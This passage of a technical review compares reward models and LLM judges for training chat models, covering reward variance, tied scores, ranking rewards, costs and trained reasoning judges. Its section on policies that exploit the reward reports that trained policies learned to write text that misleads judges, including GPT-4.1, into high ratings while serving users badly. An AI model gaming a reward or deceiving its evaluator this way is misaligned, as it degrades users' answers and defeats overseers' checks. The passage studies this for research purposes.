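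The second proof covers only the simple kind of policy described above, and both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The researchers' experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, training on a substitute reward with higher variance improved a policy more than training on the true reward did.

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. A reward model might clearly separate good responses from bad ones when they come from several chat models, as benchmark responses usually do, but give nearly the same score to all of one policy's responses. A benchmark with fixed responses cannot detect this. Low variance could explain some of the failures of the Llama-based reward models in PPO, but Malik and colleagues did not report the variance in those runs.

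The last column of the table shows how normalisation can remove the problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts their rewards into

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

using the group's own mean and standard deviation. Rewards A and B have the same even spacing, so they become identical. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by one constant would not have this effect if it bunches together only the responses of this policy.

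Rewards that put responses in the same order can still train the policy differently under GRPO. If the four rewards were 0.90, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00, the normalised values would be +1.73, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60, so training would discourage the second-best response almost as much as the worst. Normalisation also magnifies noise. If B's differences of 0.01 were random error, they would affect the policy as much as A's real differences. If all four rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

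### Tied scores from judges

Equal rewards are mainly a problem with judges, because judges use coarse scales. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often equal rewards occur in GRPO training on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge normally decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judges were two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, and the policies had only 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies.

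In one of their examples, a group of eight responses has six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. After normalisation, these become +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the two weaker responses but gets no information about which of the other six is best. When the judges gave true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the response pairs in a group had equal rewards, depending on the judge, policy and subject. In 3% to 8% of groups, all eight rewards were the same.

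Asking the judge to rate each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it also led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, by about one point out of 100 on average. With the weaker judge, it helped in only three of eight. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

GPT-OSS-20B's ratings led to slightly better training than its true-or-false verdicts, even though the ratings were less accurate, as measured by agreement with three stronger models. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers gave partial credit for close ratings, which they could not do for verdicts.

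Fewer ties did not always mean better training. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its verdict before its explanation rather than after, ties became more common in all four settings, but the policies improved on all eight tests. In one setting where GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without explanations, 69% of pairs had equal rewards and 39% of groups gave no signal during the first 80 steps, compared with 35% and 6% when it gave an explanation before each verdict. The finished policies still scored within 0.2 points of each other on both medical tests. Ties waste some of the sampled responses, but the remaining groups can be enough to train the policy.

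Zhang and colleagues also used judges for best-of-N, where a tie matters only if it is for first place. The judge's pick from four responses scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single response, and its pick from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. However, the judge and the final grader used the same list of criteria for each question, so a developer without such a list should expect smaller gains.

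### Turning comparisons into rewards

The tests so far had judges score each response separately, although many judges are built to compare two. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch wastes much of a judge's ability. The researchers trained a conventional reward model and a judge from the same Llama model on the same 40,500 human preferences, adding written explanations only for the judge. The judge was much better at ranking pairs, but this advantage almost disappeared when the judge supplied the reward.

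The reward from a chat model judge is usually the probability it assigns to the policy's response being better than a reference response. Written reasoning tends to push this probability close to 0 or 1, so two responses that both beat the reference get nearly the same reward, even if one is much better.

Wang and colleagues instead have the judge compare the sampled responses in pairs, and reward each response for the number of comparisons it wins. If the judge ranks four responses consistently, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. After GRPO's normalisation, these scores become the values in the last column of the example with rewards A and B. The method discards information about how much better one response is than another, but a consistent ranking never produces a tie. The researchers can repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts contradict one another, they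 keep the ones with the most support.

A second version compares each response with a fixed set of responses, called anchors, from an earlier model. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before it answers, with reward models and judges of the same size.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
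| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Trained judge, probabilities | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Trained judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| The same, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The first two tests rely on other language models as graders, so a policy could raise its score by learning to write what such graders rate highly. The ranking method also scored highest on MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500, which have answer keys. It avoided the loss of general knowledge seen with the other two rewards.

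The best ranking method scored 5.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than using probabilities. Both methods used the same model as the judge, so its accuracy as a ranker cannot explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from asking the judge eight times, but even with single verdicts, ranking against anchors scored 3.6 points higher than using probabilities.

Wang and colleagues did not test a closed judge. Their method would suit one because it needs only verdicts, which any chat API can return, and not token probabilities. However, it needs many verdicts. Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28, and comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64. Using eight anchors takes fewer calls than comparing every pair only when the group has more than 17 responses.

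### When the better ranker gives worse labels

A ranker can also influence a policy indirectly, by labelling the preference data for DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects responses from 30 open-weight chat models, selects two for each prompt and has a judge decide which is better. The researchers then fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B on these pairs.

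Melikidze and colleagues prompted the open-weight Qwen3-235B to judge each response, rating it from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Qwen3-235B scored 74.4 on RewardBench 2, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 83.9. Yet when they used Skywork's scores as labels in early experiments, they saw "significant degradation of the fine-tuned models" and chose Qwen3-235B instead.

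The paper gives no figures or explanation for this failure, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't show how large the effect is. The reward model may have had stylistic preferences that matter little when one response is clearly wrong, as in most RewardBench 2 items, but decide the label when both are acceptable. Skywork was still useful elsewhere in the system, where the component that predicts which pairs are worth labelling runs on a smaller Skywork-V2 model.

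The same paper has figures for a related mismatch. The researchers used each dataset both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a policy with DPO. The table compares two ways of choosing pairs for the same prompts.

| Pairs | Source of the label | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | Qwen3-235B judge | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model always wins | 10.0 | 13.7 |

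The second dataset involved no judgment of individual responses. It produced a much worse reward model but a better policy on all four tests, although most of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2. This is probably because DPO benefits from pairs with a large difference in quality, whereas a reward model needs varied examples to learn what distinguishes good responses in general. The advantage depended on the training method, since the second dataset did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

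### Policies that exploit the reward

Even an accurate reward can stop being useful as training pushes the policy toward responses that score well. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. OpenAI's early work on summaries found this in a trained reward model when the researchers relaxed the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

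Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because it takes fresh human judgments throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaced the people with a "gold-standard" model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to judges, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard. GPT-OSS-120B rated responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those ratings. They then used the small judges as rewards for three different policies and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

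Some of the small judges gave a rating straight away, much like conventional reward models, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the rest had only reinforcement learning. In the table, an agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Small judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of the policies by the end |
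|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Rose |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict the training outcome. The 14B judge with criteria had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still over-optimised. The two judges with accuracy scores of about 86 had opposite results. In every case, the policies eventually got close to the maximum rating from the small judge used to train them.

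The judges without reasoning failed in the same way as the trained reward models in earlier work. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but they didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drift. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which would hide such a decline.

Liu and colleagues read the responses that GPT-OSS-120B had rated highly and found that the policies had learned to mislead it, so reasoning had only appeared to solve the problem. The responses served the user badly but contained text that made a judge rate them well. In the most closely studied case, the policy's score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly, probably because the policy had found this strategy. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the strategy did not help.

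The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a closed model that had played no part in the training. In the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 preferred the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. A closed judge can therefore be exploited in this way even if it is stronger than the policy and outsiders can't inspect its weights. Using GPT-4.1 as the reward would probably make the problem worse, since the policy could then adapt to it directly.

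These failures came from judges trained to imitate a stronger model. Liu and colleagues also tried the original Qwen3 as a reasoning judge with no further training, which is closer to how a developer would use a closed model. This judge improved the policies very little.

Over-optimisation is harder to detect when it misleads strong judges as well as the one used in training. With a conventional reward model, a developer can notice the problem when a second, stronger judge begins to disagree. Here the stronger judge approved, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the responses. The same weakness affects other studies that rely on model graders, including the AlpacaEval 2 gains from ranking-based rewards and the medical and scientific scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Tests with answer keys are much less vulnerable, but they cover only part of what a chat model does.

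## When is a closed judge worth its cost, and can the two be combined?

A strong closed judge can cost hundreds of times as much as an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the same training run. It makes most sense when a developer needs few judgments or has no suitable preference data. A developer can also combine the two, using the reward model to rank most pairs and the judge for those that differ most from the reward model's training data.

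### The cost of one training run

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, describe a reinforcement learning run that makes a convenient example. The policy wrote four responses to each of 19,456 prompts. This gives 77,824 responses, or 116,736 comparisons if a judge compares every pair of responses to the same prompt. The cost estimate below also needs some assumptions:

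- A prompt has 300 tokens, a response 500 and the judge's instructions 300, so each comparison has 1,600 input tokens.
- The judge writes 500 tokens per comparison. The pairwise judges trained by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, settled at about this length.
- The developer pays standard prices, with no discount for repeated input.
- The reward model reads a prompt and one response, and performs two operations per parameter for each token.
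- A rented A100 GPU sustains 125 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, and costs $2 an hour.

The judge then processes 187 million input tokens and generates 58 million output tokens. The reward model needs about 10¹⁸ operations, which take one GPU 2.2 hours and cost about $4. Timings by Xu and colleagues suggest a similar 1.6 to 1.9 GPU-hours for this many passes through an 8-billion-parameter model.

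The table uses late September 2026 prices from OpenAI and the November 2026 price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Running each comparison in both orders would double the judges' costs.

| Scorer | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8B reward model | – | $4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $48 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $957 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,829 |
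| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $4,786 |

The judges cost between 11 and about 1,100 times as much as the reward model. None of the benchmark results so far covers these four models, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using the cheapest one.

The cost depends heavily on how long the judge's reasoning is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, and at 2,000 output tokens per comparison, the Astra bill would rise to about $13,500. Sampling eight responses per prompt instead of four would double the reward model's work, but comparing every pair would require 28 comparisons per prompt instead of six. Rating each response once is cheaper, and would cost about $440 with GPT-6 Sol at 350 output tokens per rating.

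These figures will soon be out of date. The forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* lists an 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. The $4 figure for the reward model assumes that a suitable model already exists. If the developer has to collect human preferences first, the labels could easily cost more than the judge.

### Speed, versions, terms and privacy

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, as their judge and were limited to 200 requests a minute. At that rate, judging all 116,736 comparisons would take almost ten hours, or nearly eight minutes for each of the run's 76 batches. A higher limit would shorten the delay, but training would still have to pause while the judge generated its explanations.

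Discounts for slower service don't solve this problem. Under OpenAI's newer price list, which covers GPT-6.2, requests that can wait two hours are 30% cheaper, and those that can wait eight hours are 40% cheaper. These discounts suit a developer labelling a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning needs rewards before the next update.

Version control is easier with a downloaded reward model, since OpenAI redirects some API names to newer models. A closed judge can also change between requests. According to the cloud-cost company Finout, requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and it affects fewer than 5% of sessions, but some rewards in a training run could then come from a different judge.

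Terms of use may rule out a closed judge. NVIDIA avoided GPT-4's labels because OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs to build competing models. A verdict used as a reward also shapes another model's weights, so it probably raises the same legal question. Privacy can also be an obstacle, because the provider receives every prompt and response, including any private user data. OpenAI offers processing within a chosen region for a 10% surcharge on eligible models, but the data still leaves the developer's systems.

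The judge's great practical advantage is that users can change its criteria in minutes. The judging prompt used by Xu and colleagues lists helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. Adding a seventh criterion takes one line, but the new prompt still needs testing, because one sensible-looking criterion lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in mathematics.

### Sending only unfamiliar pairs to the judge

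Xu and colleagues reduce the cost by calling the judge only when the reward model is uncertain. Their reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reads two responses together and estimates the difference between their rewards. They avoid scoring each response separately because two Bradley-Terry models can give the same response very different scores and still agree on every comparison, so variation in scores is a poor sign of uncertainty.

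A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons. People may be evenly divided over a pair, in which case a judge has little to add. Or the pair may be unlike the training data, in which case a stronger model may do better. The method uses only the second kind of uncertainty to choose pairs, and measures it as

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of 4,096 numbers derived from the model's hidden state for the pair, and λ is set to 10. The matrix Σ, computed in one extra pass over the training data, makes φᵀΣφ small when the pair resembles many training pairs and large when it resembles few. The model then divides its estimated reward difference by u. If the raw difference is 1.2 and u is 1.5, the result is 0.8, and the predicted chance that the first response is better falls from 77% to 69%.

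If u is below a chosen threshold, training uses the reward model's estimate. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1 decides that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that it cannot tell, and the training code converts this into a difference of +2, −2 or 0. The policy update needs only these differences. With K responses to a prompt, the advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is its average difference from the others:

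A_i = (1 / (K − 1)) × (sum over j ≠ i of d_ij)

Suppose the reward model scores a response +0.5, −0.2 and −0.4 relative to the other three. Its advantage is −0.03, so training slightly discourages it. If the judge compares the third pair instead and prefers this response, −0.4 becomes +2 and the advantage becomes +0.77. A single verdict can reverse the update, so a wrong one can push training in the wrong direction.

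The researchers compared this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
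| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the 58 most uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy by 0.7 points, as much as sending the 1,715 least uncertain ones. On RM-Bench, where the reward model was much weaker, the gain per call stayed steady for longer. Each 1% of pairs sent to the judge added about 0.3 points until the share reached 44%, and about 0.1 points after that. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls.

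The effect on trained policies was much smaller. Training with the reward model alone raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8% when the pairs were uncertain ones and 28.5% when they were random. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so these differences could be chance. The researchers did not train a policy with the judge alone, so it is unclear how much the judge could have improved the policy.

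DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, but a closed judge could replace it because the method uses only the judge's verdict. In the cost example, sending 18% of pairs to GPT-6 Astra would cost about $880 instead of $4,786. The reward model would cost about $22, more than before because it processes every pair in both orders. Routing might also limit over-optimisation, since a policy that exploits a reward model often drifts towards unfamiliar responses. The experiments did not test this.

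### Judges trained to reason before deciding

A developer can train a language model to reason about a pair of responses before choosing between them, instead of calling a separate judge. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a simple reward for matching the verdict in the preference data. Nobody has to label the reasoning, because training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to correct verdicts.

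J1, from Meta, trains a judge on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, 17,000 for real chatbot prompts and 5,000 for maths problems. For the chatbot prompts, a language model wrote each worse response by answering an altered version of the request. For maths, the worse response has the wrong final answer. In training, the judge sees each pair in both orders and gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Even so, when Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in a correctness test, the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 22% of pairs. A version that rates each response separately gave both the same score on only 14%.

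*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model first writes criteria suited to the question, then writes a critique and rates each response from 1 to 10. It is trained on examples and then by reinforcement learning on 237,000 items, with a reward of +1 if the best response gets the highest rating and −1 if not. Developers can improve its rankings by sampling 32 sets of ratings and adding them up. A scalar reward model, also built on Gemma 2 27B, can discard the half of the samples it scores as least reliable.

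*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, built on Qwen3-14B, that is designed to avoid unnecessary reasoning. The judge first names the better response in a single token. Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts. If the gap is at least 5, so that one verdict is at least 148 times as likely as the other, the judge stops. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. During reinforcement learning, each pair appears once with A as the forced first verdict and once with B, so the judge has to learn to correct wrong first verdicts.

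The next table combines results from the three papers. Its last two columns come from Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark with both Chatbot Arena votes and correctness labels.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 67.1 | 57.6 |
| o1-mini | Closed judge | 87.1 | 80.8 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight judge | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
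| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight judge | 85.4 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Trained judge | 93.3 | 82.7 | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| CAMEL 14B | Trained judge | 92.4 | 81.9 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Trained judge | 86.0 | – | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 samples, filtered | Trained judge | 90.4 | – | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Scalar reward model | 81.7 | – | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar reward model | 95.1 | 73.8 | – | – |

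J1 and CAMEL beat both closed judges, GPT-4o and o1-mini, on RewardBench and RM-Bench. But GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the closed judges of late 2026. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained as a judge, beat J1 on every benchmark except RewardBench.

J1's training improved its judgment of correctness far more than its judgment of taste. J1 gained 13.2 points over Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from, on RM-Bench and 7.2 on correctness, but only 0.4 on human votes. This fits its training pairs, which contrast a sound answer with a wrong or off-target one.

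DeepSeek's two models allow a fairer comparison of reasoning and scalar scores, since both started from Gemma 2 27B and were trained on nearly the same preference data. The scalar model did better on human votes and correctness, but DeepSeek-GRM did better on RewardBench and on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where it scored 69.0 to the scalar model's 57.9. With a single sample, DeepSeek-GRM's average over all four tests was only 1.3 points higher.

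Zhu and colleagues report that CAMEL, when it always reflects, beats the best earlier model by an average of 3.2 points across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The comparison is unfair to J1, whose JudgeBench score of 60.0% counts a pair as correct only if J1 judges it correctly with the responses in both orders. Without that requirement, J1's accuracy is about 70.8%, less than a point below CAMEL's 71.6%. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-V2, which had already scored more than 10 points higher than CAMEL on JudgeBench.

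### A range between prompting and training

Comparing a prompted judge with a trained reward model involves two separate choices, whether to train on preference data and whether to have the model write out its reasoning. CAMEL's experiments vary both on the same model, Qwen3-14B.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Prompted, immediate verdict | 71.9 |
| Prompted, with reflection | 73.8 |
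| Fine-tuned on verdicts, immediate verdict | 76.0 |
| CAMEL, immediate verdict | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, reflecting only when unsure | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without forced first verdicts, always reflecting | 82.7 |
| CAMEL, always reflecting | 82.9 |

Reflection added 1.9 points to the untrained model and 6.1 to CAMEL, so training and reasoning worked better together than separately. The forced first verdicts, which Zhu and colleagues call crucial, added only 0.2 points to the average. CAMEL is close to a conventional reward model when it gives an immediate verdict, because it computes a preference in one pass and writes no explanation, but the same weights act as a reasoning judge when it reflects.

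Outsiders can improve a closed model's judgments somewhat by refining the prompt or averaging several ratings, but reinforcement learning requires access to the weights or a training service. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. A provider can train its own models, so its in-house reward model could be a trained judge built on its best chat model.

### Which option suits which task and budget

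For reinforcement learning on ordinary chat, a trained reward model is usually the better choice. It costs a few dollars in the example, returns scores quickly and can come from the same model family as the policy, which mattered a lot in Ai2's PPO experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judges that write out their reasoning are slow, which hinders their use in large reinforcement learning runs.

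A closed judge is easier to justify for thousands of judgments than for hundreds of thousands. Under the same assumptions, comparing 10,000 pairs in both orders with GPT-6 Astra costs $820, or $410 at OpenAI's batch price. Ten thousand pairs are enough to audit a reward model or label a first dataset in a new domain, if the provider's terms allow it. Routing suits budgets in between, especially when the reward model does well on familiar prompts but poorly on new ones.

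*Interaction-as-a-Judge* used both approaches to build websites and games. A prompted AI agent tested games and repaired faults in a loop. It fixed 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when it checked only the code. For reinforcement learning, the researchers instead used a reward model trained on human choices, and the resulting policy's win rate against its starting model rose by 6.7 percentage points.

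A trained judge makes most sense for developers who will use it in many runs or who cannot send data to a provider. Training DeepSeek-GRM-27B took about 35 hours on 128 A100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $8,900, more than nine runs of the example would cost with GPT-6 Sol. J1 needed far less data than DeepSeek-GRM-27B, but training either one requires expertise in reinforcement learning.

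If the aim is to match the tastes of a particular group of users, the money is probably better spent on collecting their choices. Data of this kind gave small reward models their lead on Reddit stories.
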